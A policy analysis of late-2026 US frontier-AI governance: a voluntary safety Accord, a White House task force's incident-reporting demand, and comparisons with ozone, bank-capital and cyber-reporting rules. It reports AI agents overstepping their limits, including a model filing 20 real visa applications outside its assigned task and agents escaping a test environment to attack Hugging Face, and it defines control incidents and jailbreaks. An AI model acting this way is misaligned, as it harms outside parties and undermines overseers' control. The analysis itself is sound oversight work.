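The pact's wording would make it hard to enforce in any case. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies for the committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" put the four layers in place. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The only thing the companies say they "will" do is meet regularly. Martin is right about those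 verbs, but the companies also say they "are committed to doing this", a firmer promise than "should" alone.

A public promise can still have legal consequences, even if Trump's label doesn't create them. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. If a developer advertised that it followed the Accord but never hired an auditor, the FTC could make a similar case. It is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts. Anthropic and OpenAI were also considering selling shares to the public. If they did, false claims about safety controls could mislead investors.

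The board committee may matter most here. Under Delaware law, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. These suits rarely succeed, but they are easier to bring when a committee has received written reports about a problem and done nothing. To reduce that risk, a company might ask its auditors for vaguer reports.

### The December timetable

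The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026, 65 days later, members of the government's AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement on the meeting, which gives these dates:

| Date | Step | How firm the commitment is |
|---|---|---|
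| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The companies "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | Each company "will aim" to do so |

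The meeting somewhat supports the argument that voluntary rules become stricter over time. In just over two months, a page of general promises gained deadlines and a group of officials who could ask about them. But the statement mentions no penalty for missing a deadline, and its wording is weakest on the board committee, the layer most likely to have legal consequences.

The companies plan to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could spend that month, January, helping to design the standards, but it would then be judging its own work, which financial auditors generally aren't allowed to do. It could instead learn how the company's systems work.

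David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, said in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". He pointed out that new generations of models now arrive only weeks apart. The minimum standards are due 124 days after the signing, so companies could release several models before the standards exist. The Super Intelligence Force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February, a day after the target date for the board committees to meet, so its members will have to write most of the report before they have much material from the auditors.

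## How incident reporting is being drafted

None of the Accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government when one of its models does something dangerous. To get that information, the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, declared on 9 October that AI developers must report incidents immediately. Officials then started working out what counts as an incident, who should receive the reports and what happens to a company that doesn't report one.

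### The task force and its charter

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, with the SEC's and the Federal Reserve's ways of managing risk as models. He has three vice-chairs:

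- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel office.

Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members of the White House AI task force, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing, despite its work with operators of critical infrastructure.

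The White House released few details at first, so early accounts of the task force's charter come from the press. The task force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. It will also consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the task force will look at how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

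The report must also cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation. As the Hindustan Times describes this requirement, officials could study a rule's drawbacks and still recommend it. The headline of AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) suggests a firmer instruction.

The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. But Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that they began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. On 15 October the task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science and technology advisers. Sacks co-chaired the council in the spring. If he still co-chairs it, he can influence the task force's evidence as well as its discussions.

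### From a visa form to a demand

The demand for reports followed an accident at Anthropic. One of its models was assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

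Anthropic told the State Department about the incident on Thursday 8 October and published a report on it and other incidents the next day. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a statement the task force gave Axios that Friday. The statement described reporting and fixing incidents as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies the following week that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

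Anthropic, the first company to draw this warning, had reported the incident itself. Officials may have thought it did so too late, since the last application was at least 38 days old by then.

At the meeting on 15 October, Michael got the job of building a system to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a separate working group on the Accord. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. Michael therefore seems to have started designing the process before anyone had decided whether companies would be legally required to use it.

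| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October | Task force declares that developers must report incidents | No statute or penalty named |
| 15 October | Michael takes charge of the reporting process | None for companies |
| 16 October | NIST, the NSA and CISA publish incident practices | Voluntary |
| 12 November | Task force discusses national reporting standards and legal protection | None yet for companies |
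| 3 December | Officials and Accord companies set dates for internal controls | Voluntary |

### What counts as an incident

The only detailed definition so far is in the practices of 16 October. They are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes two kinds of event:

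- A control incident happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits on its task or the measures that keep humans in charge.
- A near-miss falls short of that but carries an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of it.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the event isn't mainly a control incident. The table applies the definition to real and invented cases.

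| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Probably | It left its assigned task, though a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms aren't "significant" |
| OpenAI's agents leave their test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Yes | For Hugging Face it is also an ordinary cybersecurity incident |
| An agent tries to leave its test network and a firewall stops it | Near-miss | The attempt failed, but a similar one could succeed |
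| A user tricks a model into writing malicious software | No | The user asked for it |
| Criminals use a model to attack a bank | No | The criminals directed it |

The October definition suits a document about keeping agents under control, but it would be too narrow for Michael's system, which should also cover hacks and jailbreaks. A reporting rule that copied it would leave out the kind of jailbreak that reportedly led the government to restrict Anthropic's Fable model in June.

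Near-misses create the opposite problem. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a month and the company's controls block a forbidden action in one of every 10,000. That developer alone would have 100 near-misses a month. If officials required reports of them all, they would struggle to find the few that matter. The October practices recommend scoring incidents by severity, and a rule could require reports only above a certain score. But companies would need a common scale. Otherwise, each could set its own so that few incidents counted as severe.

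The practices also advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their setup, and to limit agents to an approved list of network destinations. Such a list would probably have kept Anthropic's model off the State Department's website.

Some campaigners want companies to report even when nothing has gone wrong. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Officials could then learn, before any accident, that a company was handing more of its research to AI. But these would be regular disclosures, which need different deadlines and probably different legal authority from emergency reports.

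### How fast, to whom and in public or private

The task force wants reports "immediately", but it hasn't said what event starts the reporting period. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that many AI companies disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, some only after independent researchers had found them. A company may report late because it is hiding an incident or because it hasn't noticed it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. A three-day limit counted from the attack would have expired before OpenAI knew it had an incident to report.

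If the reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring gets more time. A rule can reduce this problem by also requiring companies to keep and check logs of what their agents do. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A federal rule could require a few facts immediately and a full explanation later, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong.

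It is also unclear who should get the report. Anthropic told the State Department, whose website was involved, and informed the task force that the activity had stopped. Michael's process would presumably give companies a single place to report, but his office is in a military department with an interest in keeping AI failures secret from adversaries. CISA would be a more natural choice for incidents that threaten hospitals or power companies, and it helped write the October practices, but it has no seat on the task force. A private organisation at risk also needs to hear quickly, and a report to the Pentagon doesn't guarantee that.

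A developer may worry about who else in government will read its incident report. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the group will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. Prosecutors won't necessarily see incident reports as a result, but a company's lawyers will want a written answer about whether they will before sending one.

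Hoefer wants AI governance to rest on a shared factual record, which supports making at least part of each report public. Other developers could then fix the same weakness, and researchers could see whether incidents were becoming more common. Details of a flaw would have to stay secret until it was patched. Anthropic's public report confirmed several incidents without naming the systems affected. A rule could let developers do the same at first and require a fuller account after the repairs.

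### What stands behind "must"

Only a statute could give the task force's demand legal force, and Aydogan's account of the October statement doesn't mention one. The reported charter makes the claim of an existing obligation look even weaker, since it leaves open whether labs should have a legal duty to report. On 9 October, six days before it formally adopted the charter, the task force announced that labs had to report. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the whole initiative lacked authorisation from Congress.

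Some existing powers could support part of a reporting requirement.

| Power | What the government could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from developers by regulation or subpoena | Courts might doubt that the Act covers every kind of safety incident |
| FTC Act | Order named companies to answer questions in writing | The FTC mostly uses this for studies, not for emergency reports |
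| Export controls | Restrict foreign access to a silent company's model | This punishes a company but creates no general duty to report |
| Federal contracts | Make reporting a condition of selling AI to the government | Companies without such contracts wouldn't have to report |

The Defense Production Act looks like the strongest legal basis for requiring incident reports, if Congress keeps the relevant powers in force, because the Biden administration already used it to survey AI developers. Someone who wilfully ignores a valid demand can face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is tiny for a large developer. The government would also find it harder to link an AI agent's unauthorised visa applications to national defence than an agent's break-in at a power company.

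The FTC's power has a practical advantage because its chairman helps lead the task force. Without waiting for Congress, he could order the main developers to describe all their incidents from the past year. Requiring them to keep reporting new incidents within hours would be a less familiar use of that power.

The federal cyber incident rule for critical infrastructure doesn't solve the problem either, because it is aimed mainly at organisations that suffer attacks, not at developers whose models misbehave.

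Federal criminal law also gives companies a reason to stay silent. It is a crime to lie to federal officials, but generally not to withhold information unless a law requires disclosure. If a developer sends a rushed report and an official suspects it of deliberately misleading the government, the developer could be in more trouble than if it had sent nothing. A rule could address this by protecting honest mistakes in early reports.

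Developers still have some practical reasons to comply with the demand. Every large developer remembers what happened to Anthropic's models in June, and most want government customers. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in mid-October the administration was also embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A developer might report an incident because it feared an investigation under some other law. But fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to hide an incident, and officials were worried about this by November.

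### The November change of direction

The task force discussed legal protection on 12 November, but reporters give different accounts of whom officials wanted to protect.

CNA, carrying a Reuters story based on an official statement, describes options to let critical infrastructure companies report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". Bloomberg's account, carried in Egypt by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, focuses on AI companies. An anonymous administration official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when an AI attack has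 overwhelmed their defences.

The three versions may describe one policy with different emphases, and all of them could cover an AI company that is itself the victim of an attack. But in the visa case, Anthropic's own model caused the problem. Relief for victims of attacks wouldn't help Anthropic in that case, though the relief Bloomberg's source described might.

The official statement also did not specify whether reporting would be voluntary or which sectors would have to report, as Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) notes. Officials did not explain how new protection would fit with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that monitor their networks and share information about threats. That law was due to expire in December.

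Agencies can offer only limited protection by themselves. The FTC could decide not to pursue a company, but it couldn't stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. A 12-month promise would also expire long before the government's deadline for seeking civil penalties, which is generally five years. A company that reported an incident in December 2026 could face a different administration in January 2029, with nearly three years left before that deadline. Its lawyers would probably want a statute, or at least a signed agreement.

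In Congress, Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Some senators, by contrast, want to limit cyber liability and state enforcement, a plan that the privacy group EPIC opposes in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

### Protection and deterrence

The argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that they know about incidents long before the government does, and won't share what they know if it will be used against them. FDD (2026), a foreign policy think tank, makes this argument about Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, and expects companies to hold back information that could create liability or antitrust problems. An early report can also help other organisations prevent the same attack, but the reporting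 company isn't paid for this benefit.

Officials add that AI has made standards of protection outdated. A bank that had reasonable defences in the spring might not withstand an AI-driven attack in the autumn, and punishing it for that would do little good. This is a fair point, but the law often requires only reasonable care, so such a bank already has an argument against a penalty. Broad relief would spare it the cost of making that argument, but would also help companies whose defences were never reasonable.

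The case against protection is that the threat of liability makes companies spend money on safety. Suppose a developer faces a 20% chance of an incident that would cost it $10 million in fines and damages. A monitoring system costing $1 million would cut the chance to 5%, saving $1.5 million on average, so it is worth buying. If the government cuts the company's liability to $2 million, the system saves only $300,000 in liability, and the company may not buy it. The risk to its reputation could still persuade it to, but a confidential report does less damage than a public one.

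Some also doubt that legal protection produces much useful reporting. The Internet Governance Project's *defending cyberspace rethinking cybersecurity production in the frontier era* (2026) finds a "stark mismatch" between Washington's enthusiasm for the 2015 law and how its protections and sharing system worked in practice. That law covers information about cyber threats, and protection may matter more when developers report their own failures, which is more embarrassing. Still, the law's record is a reason not to assume that companies will report incidents once they have legal protection.

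A lot depends on who gets the protection. Suppose again that an incident would cost a company $10 million if regulators or victims took action, and that the company thinks there is a 20% chance of discovery if it stays silent. The table shows the extra penalty for silence that would make reporting as cheap as hiding.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence before any extra penalty | Extra penalty needed |
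|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $10 million | $2 million | $40 million |
| Liability cut to $2 million for everyone | $2 million | $0.4 million | $8 million |
| Liability cut to $2 million only for companies that report | $2 million | $2 million | None |

In the first case, a $40 million penalty would raise the cost of being caught to $50 million, so a 20% chance of being caught would cost the company $10 million on average. The numbers are invented, and real companies can't estimate these chances so precisely, but the table shows why officials should protect only companies that report promptly, rather than every company that has an incident. Geller's description doesn't mention this condition. If the guidance doesn't include it, agencies would lose some deterrence and gain little reporting.

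Regulators could also promise not to use a company's report as evidence against it, but still act on what they found out independently. Careful companies could then report more freely, while careless ones would remain at risk. It would be difficult to prove later that the regulators had found their evidence independently.

Australia has set up a Cyber Incident Review Board to study major incidents without assigning fault. According to a newsletter on Lawfare, the board's approach to liability will probably limit its impact, so no-fault reviews don't necessarily avoid the dispute over liability.

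### The draft in December

Michael told the November meeting he was making progress on national reporting standards, but the task force doesn't appear to have published a draft by early December. On 3 December, the Accord companies discussed internal controls with officials. According to CNA, these controls are meant to stop models from accessing other systems "in unexpected ways", which would cover accidents like the visa applications. CNA gives no date for the reporting standards, so companies may have to design their monitoring before they know which incidents the government wants reported.

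## The same disputes in other US rulemaking

Agencies have had many of the same arguments over rules unrelated to AI, and some of those arguments are much better documented. President Obama stopped a finished air pollution rule in 2011. Bank regulators have been revising a 2023 proposal on bank capital for more than three years. CISA still hasn't issued the cyberattack reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022.

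### The ozone standard Obama stopped

Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and damages people's lungs. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and to review it every five years. EPA can't consider costs when it sets the limit, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001.

In 2008, under President George W. Bush, EPA set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion (ppb). Its scientific advisers had unanimously recommended 60 to 70, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Looking Back at the Ozone Retreat*. Obama's EPA reopened the question in 2009 and proposed a limit in that range in January 2010, according to Winston & Strawn's *Obama Requests That EPA Administrator Withdraw Proposed New Ozone NAAQS* (2011). EPA estimated that the change would save $13 billion to $100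 billion in health costs, according to JURIST's *Obama withdraws EPA smog standards* (2011). It estimated that compliance would cost $19 billion to $90 billion. The ranges overlap too much to show whether the change was worth the money, though by law that question wasn't supposed to affect the limit.

EPA sent OIRA a final draft with a limit of 70 ppb on 11 July 2011, and officials held two meetings about it on 16 August. The White House's *Meeting Record* (2011) for one meeting lists the heads of groups representing oil companies, chemical makers, manufacturers and other businesses. The record for the other lists lung specialists, paediatricians and environmental campaigners. Obama's chief of staff, William Daley, and the head of OIRA, Cass Sunstein, are on both lists, so both sides met the same senior officials. The records don't show what anyone told Obama.

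On 2 September, 53 days after the draft reached OIRA, Obama announced that he had asked EPA to withdraw it. Sunstein gave three reasons in his letter to Lisa Jackson, the head of EPA (Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (2011)):

- The law didn't require a new limit until the next review in 2013, so issuing one now could create needless uncertainty.
- The advisers had relied on research published up to 2006, and a newer scientific review had already begun.
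- Other recent EPA rules, such as those on trucks and on pollution that crosses state lines, would reduce ozone anyway.

Obama (2011), in *Statement on the Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards*, also pointed to the 2013 review and said he didn't want state and local governments to start implementing a standard that would soon change. He also mentioned regulatory burdens and the recovering economy. Sunstein didn't list costs among his three reasons, and he had a legal motive to leave them out, since he acknowledged in the same letter that EPA couldn't consider them. But he ended the letter by telling Jackson that the president wanted to minimise regulatory costs.

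Legal Planet's *The Ozone Rule* (2011) criticised other omissions in Sunstein's argument, which was only about timing. He didn't dispute that the rule would save many lives or claim that newer research supported a looser limit.

The Regulatory Review's *Obama's Ozone Decision Shows Clearly Who's in Charge* (2011) focused more on the sentence in the letter where Sunstein wrote that the president had "instructed" him to return the rule. The Clean Air Act gives the decision to the head of EPA, and lawyers disagree about whether a president can make it for her or can only dismiss her if he dislikes what she decides. Presidents had usually been vague about who made such decisions, but Obama openly took responsibility in the first letter OIRA sent during his presidency to return a rule.

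Morgan Lewis' *Obama Administration Withdraws Draft Ozone Ambient Air Quality Standards* explains that the withdrawal left the 2008 limit in force and that the administration went ahead with implementing it. Health and environmental groups sued over the withdrawal, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in February 2012 because dropping a draft isn't a final decision that judges can review. The same court upheld the 75 ppb health limit in 2013. After EPA missed the 2013 review deadline, environmental groups sued again, and in 2014 a judge ordered the agency to decide by 1 October 2015. On that day EPA adopted a limit of 70 ppb, the same limit as in the draft Obama had stopped.

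The limit therefore arrived four years late, and Sunstein's argument about timing looks weaker in hindsight because the 2013 review he relied on finished more than two years late. A defender of the decision could answer that EPA had newer science behind the 2015 limit, which survived a court challenge in 2019. Obama could only postpone the question, because the law required EPA to return to it and let outsiders sue when the agency was late. By contrast, no law required Trump to revisit the text of his AI order after he called off its signing in May 2026.

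### Bank capital and the percentage everyone quoted

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put into the business plus the profits it has kept. If a bank funds $100 of loans with $10 of capital and $90 of deposits and other borrowing, it can lose $10 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum level of capital, which is higher for banks with riskier assets. Banks tend to want a lower minimum because borrowing usually costs them less than shareholders' money does.

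After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators from the major economies agreed on new capital standards known as Basel III. On 27 July 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed rules to carry out the final part of those standards. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) says the proposal also responded to the banking turmoil of that March, when several banks failed.

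The agencies estimated that the proposal would raise the affected banks' capital requirements by 16% overall, according to the National Law Review. But they believed most large banks already held enough capital to meet the new minimum, which they planned to phase in over three years.

The Fed, the FDIC and the OCC wrote a single text, so banks with different supervisors would face the same rule. Each agency therefore had to approve it. The Fed's board voted 4–2, with Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller against, and the FDIC's voted 3–2 (RegReport, *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30*, 2023). The public knew from the first day who had objected. By contrast, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, which jointly lead the AI framework, have published neither votes nor dissents.

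Banks argued that higher capital requirements would make them lend less. *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan* (Schroeder, Reuters) reports that they persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Fed for changes. The dissenting Fed governors doubted that the benefits of so much extra capital would exceed the costs. Supporters replied that banks with more capital can keep lending in a crisis and are less likely to need a taxpayer-funded rescue. Michael Barr, who led the plan as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, accepted in *The Next Steps on Capital* (2024) that "capital has costs too". The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how much capital was enough, and they could argue directly over the percentage.

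Barr and Fed chair Jerome Powell promised "broad and material" changes (Brookings, *The Basel III endgame*, 2024). On 10 September 2024, Barr announced a revision that would cut the capital increase for the largest banks from 19% to 9% and exempt other banks from much of the plan (PwC, *Basel III endgame*, 2024). Eight days later, Powell said the agencies had negotiated these changes and would "move as a group" to publish them for comment (RegReport, *Powell, with his support, involvement, stands behind Basel III endgame re-proposal*, 2024). The agencies had not published them by the time Trump took office.

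Barr gave up the vice chair's job in early 2025 to avoid a legal fight with Trump, but stayed on the board. Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over. On 19 March 2026, the agencies issued three new proposals to replace the 2023 one, according to Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026). The new proposals would cut the largest banks' capital requirements by about 4.8%, as Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* reports. Holland & Knight (2026) give the estimates for smaller banks.

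| Date | Stage | Estimated change for the largest banks | Estimated change for other banks | If one of the largest banks must now hold $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Proposal | +19% | Part of the 16% overall increase | $119 billion |
| September 2024 | Announced revision, never published as a proposal | +9% | Exempt from much of the plan | $109 billion |
| March 2026 | New proposals | −4.8% | −5.2% for regional banks, −7.8% for community banks | $95.2 billion |

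The last column applies each percentage to the same hypothetical bank. The real amounts would differ, because the agencies made their estimates years apart and from different starting points. But the table does show the direction and rough size of each change. Nobody can show either for the AI orders.

Even this number depends on which changes it includes. For regional banks, Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026) puts the cut from the main proposal at 3%, or more than 5% when combined with planned changes to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. A similar difference may explain why the Real Estate Roundtable's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026) reports a cut of 2.4% for the largest banks. Both 2.4% and 4.8% could be honest figures, so a bank could quote the lower one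 to play down its victory and a critic could quote the higher one.

A single percentage also leaves out arguments about particular clauses. Banks don't currently need capital against credit card limits that customers haven't used, because they can cancel those limits at any time. The new proposal would treat 10% of an unused limit as if the bank had already lent it, so a customer with $10,000 left on a card would count as a $1,000 loan. Banks say this could lead them to offer less of this credit, while regulators doubt that banks would cancel the limits in a crisis, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian report.

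By the autumn, some banks cared more about making the rule last than about further cuts. About half a dozen executives told Schroeder they hoped Democratic appointees at the Fed would vote for the rule, which might discourage a later board from reversing it. Two of those appointees, Lisa Cook and Philip Jefferson, had voted for the March proposals but reserved judgement on the final version, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Barr voted against the proposals and warned that they would increase risks to the financial system. Bowman called her approach to the extra capital requirement for the biggest banks a compromise, since the industry's preferred version would have lowered requirements further than some people were comfortable with.

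The rule wasn't yet final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on it that month (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has already sued the Fed and Bowman, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the rule. The Fed replied that the suit is premature because the rule is still pending (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). The formal process, with its published proposals and recorded votes, hasn't prevented suspicions of private lobbying, but it gives critics a specific decision they can challenge later.

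### The cyber incident rule that Congress ordered

For years, the government mostly relied on companies to volunteer information about cyberattacks. After several serious ones, including the 2021 attack that shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Covered organisations will have to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

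Congress wrote those time limits into the Act, let CISA subpoena organisations that fail to report, and limited how regulators and courts can use reports against the organisations that submit them. Officials drafting the reporting standards for AI developers have no equivalent law. Congress did, however, leave CISA to decide which organisations and incidents the rule would cover, and much of the dispute has been over those questions.

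The Act gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late, which made the final rule due in October 2025. It missed that deadline too. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions scheduling problems from a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA then missed its own September 2026 target and sent the final rule to OIRA on 1 October, almost a year after the legal deadline.

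OIRA was still reviewing the rule on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The review's normal 90-day limit expires on 30 December, but officials can extend it. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. Nobody outside the government has seen the final text, so the published details come from the Act and the 2024 proposal.

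CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The sectors, which include energy, health care, finance and transport, are so broad that most companies operate in at least one. Small businesses would be exempt unless they met sector-specific criteria.

Industry groups and members of Congress objected that this went too far. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says one source of the problem was that CISA described the sectors using old government plans, many from 2015. The writers of those plans hadn't been trying to define who should be regulated. An organisation could even meet a sector's criteria without belonging to the sector.

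Hackers sometimes break into a small supplier to reach a power company, and if only power companies had to report incidents, CISA might learn of the attack too late. A broad definition would cover the supplier, but CISA, already short of staff, would also have to read many reports of incidents with no wider importance. Rules on frontier models involve the same choice between missing small models that are dangerous and covering many that aren't dangerous.

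Companies also complain about having to report the same attack to several agencies. Suppose hackers steal military data from a defence contractor whose shares trade publicly, and the company pays them a ransom. Under the proposal and the existing rules, it could owe all of these reports:

| What the company reports | Who receives it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | CISA | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it has happened |
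| The ransom payment | CISA | 24 hours after payment |
| The attack | Department of War | 72 hours after discovery |
| The attack, if it matters to investors | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that it matters |

The company wouldn't have to report to CISA if it had already given similar information to another agency that has an agreement with CISA to share it, so how much the exemption helps depends on how many agreements CISA signs. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The final text will show whether that worked. Until then, companies can still ask for meetings at OIRA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber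 Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, advertised OIRA's review to clients as a last chance to be heard.

CISA missed its statutory deadline. The companies following the rule most closely had little reason to sue, because each month of delay saved them compliance costs. The public might have benefited from earlier reports, but an ordinary citizen would struggle to show a judge that the delay had caused a particular harm.

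The Act helped the rule survive a change of president. CISA proposed it under Biden and kept working on it under Trump. Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal for AI developers, by contrast, lost its mandate when Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump could have told CISA to narrow its rule, but only Congress could repeal the requirement to write one.

### The cases beside the AI orders

The table compares the three rules with Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026.

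| | Ozone limit | Bank capital | Cyber incident reports | AI orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Clean Air Act | Banking statutes | A 2022 Act that requires this rule | Presidential orders; the 2023 reporting duty also relied on the Defense Production Act |
| Public record | Proposal, comments, lists of meetings, a letter giving reasons | Proposals, comments, recorded votes | Proposal, comments, lists of OIRA meetings | Signed orders and Commerce's 2024 proposal; the May 2026 draft only through a leak |
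| Measurable standard | Parts per billion of ozone | Percentage change in required capital | Hours to report, but with a disputed definition of who must | 10^26 training operations in 2023; a classified test in 2026 |
| Deadline | Review every five years, which EPA missed in 2013 | The regulators' own targets | October 2025, which CISA missed | Set by the president, who can change them |
| Judicial review | None of the withdrawal itself, but courts reviewed the limit and enforced the late review | Available once the rule is final | Available once the rule is final | Very limited; the 2026 order gives nobody a right to sue |

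The three cases are closer to frontier AI than a typical federal rule is, because each involved powerful companies, real technical uncertainty and a White House that cared about the result. They aren't a representative sample of federal rules.

These cases also weaken the idea that a formal process protects a strict rule. Obama stopped the ozone limit after years of scientific review and public comment. Opponents of the 2023 capital proposal delayed it until a new administration could replace the proposed increase with a cut. The formal process mainly added a public account of what officials had proposed, who objected and, for ozone, why Obama rejected the limit. People still argue about his motives, but they can at least challenge the reasons he gave. For the cancelled AI signing, they have a few remarks by Trump and conflicting reports of phone calls.

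### Where the comparison fails

AI has no agreed unit of risk. Scientists can estimate how many more people will fall ill at 75 ppb of ozone than at 70, and regulators can use records of past losses to judge how much capital a bank needs. These estimates are uncertain, but both sides of a dispute are estimating the same thing. The numbers in AI rules measure things other than risk, such as the computation used in training, success at hacking tasks, or the number of days officials have for review.

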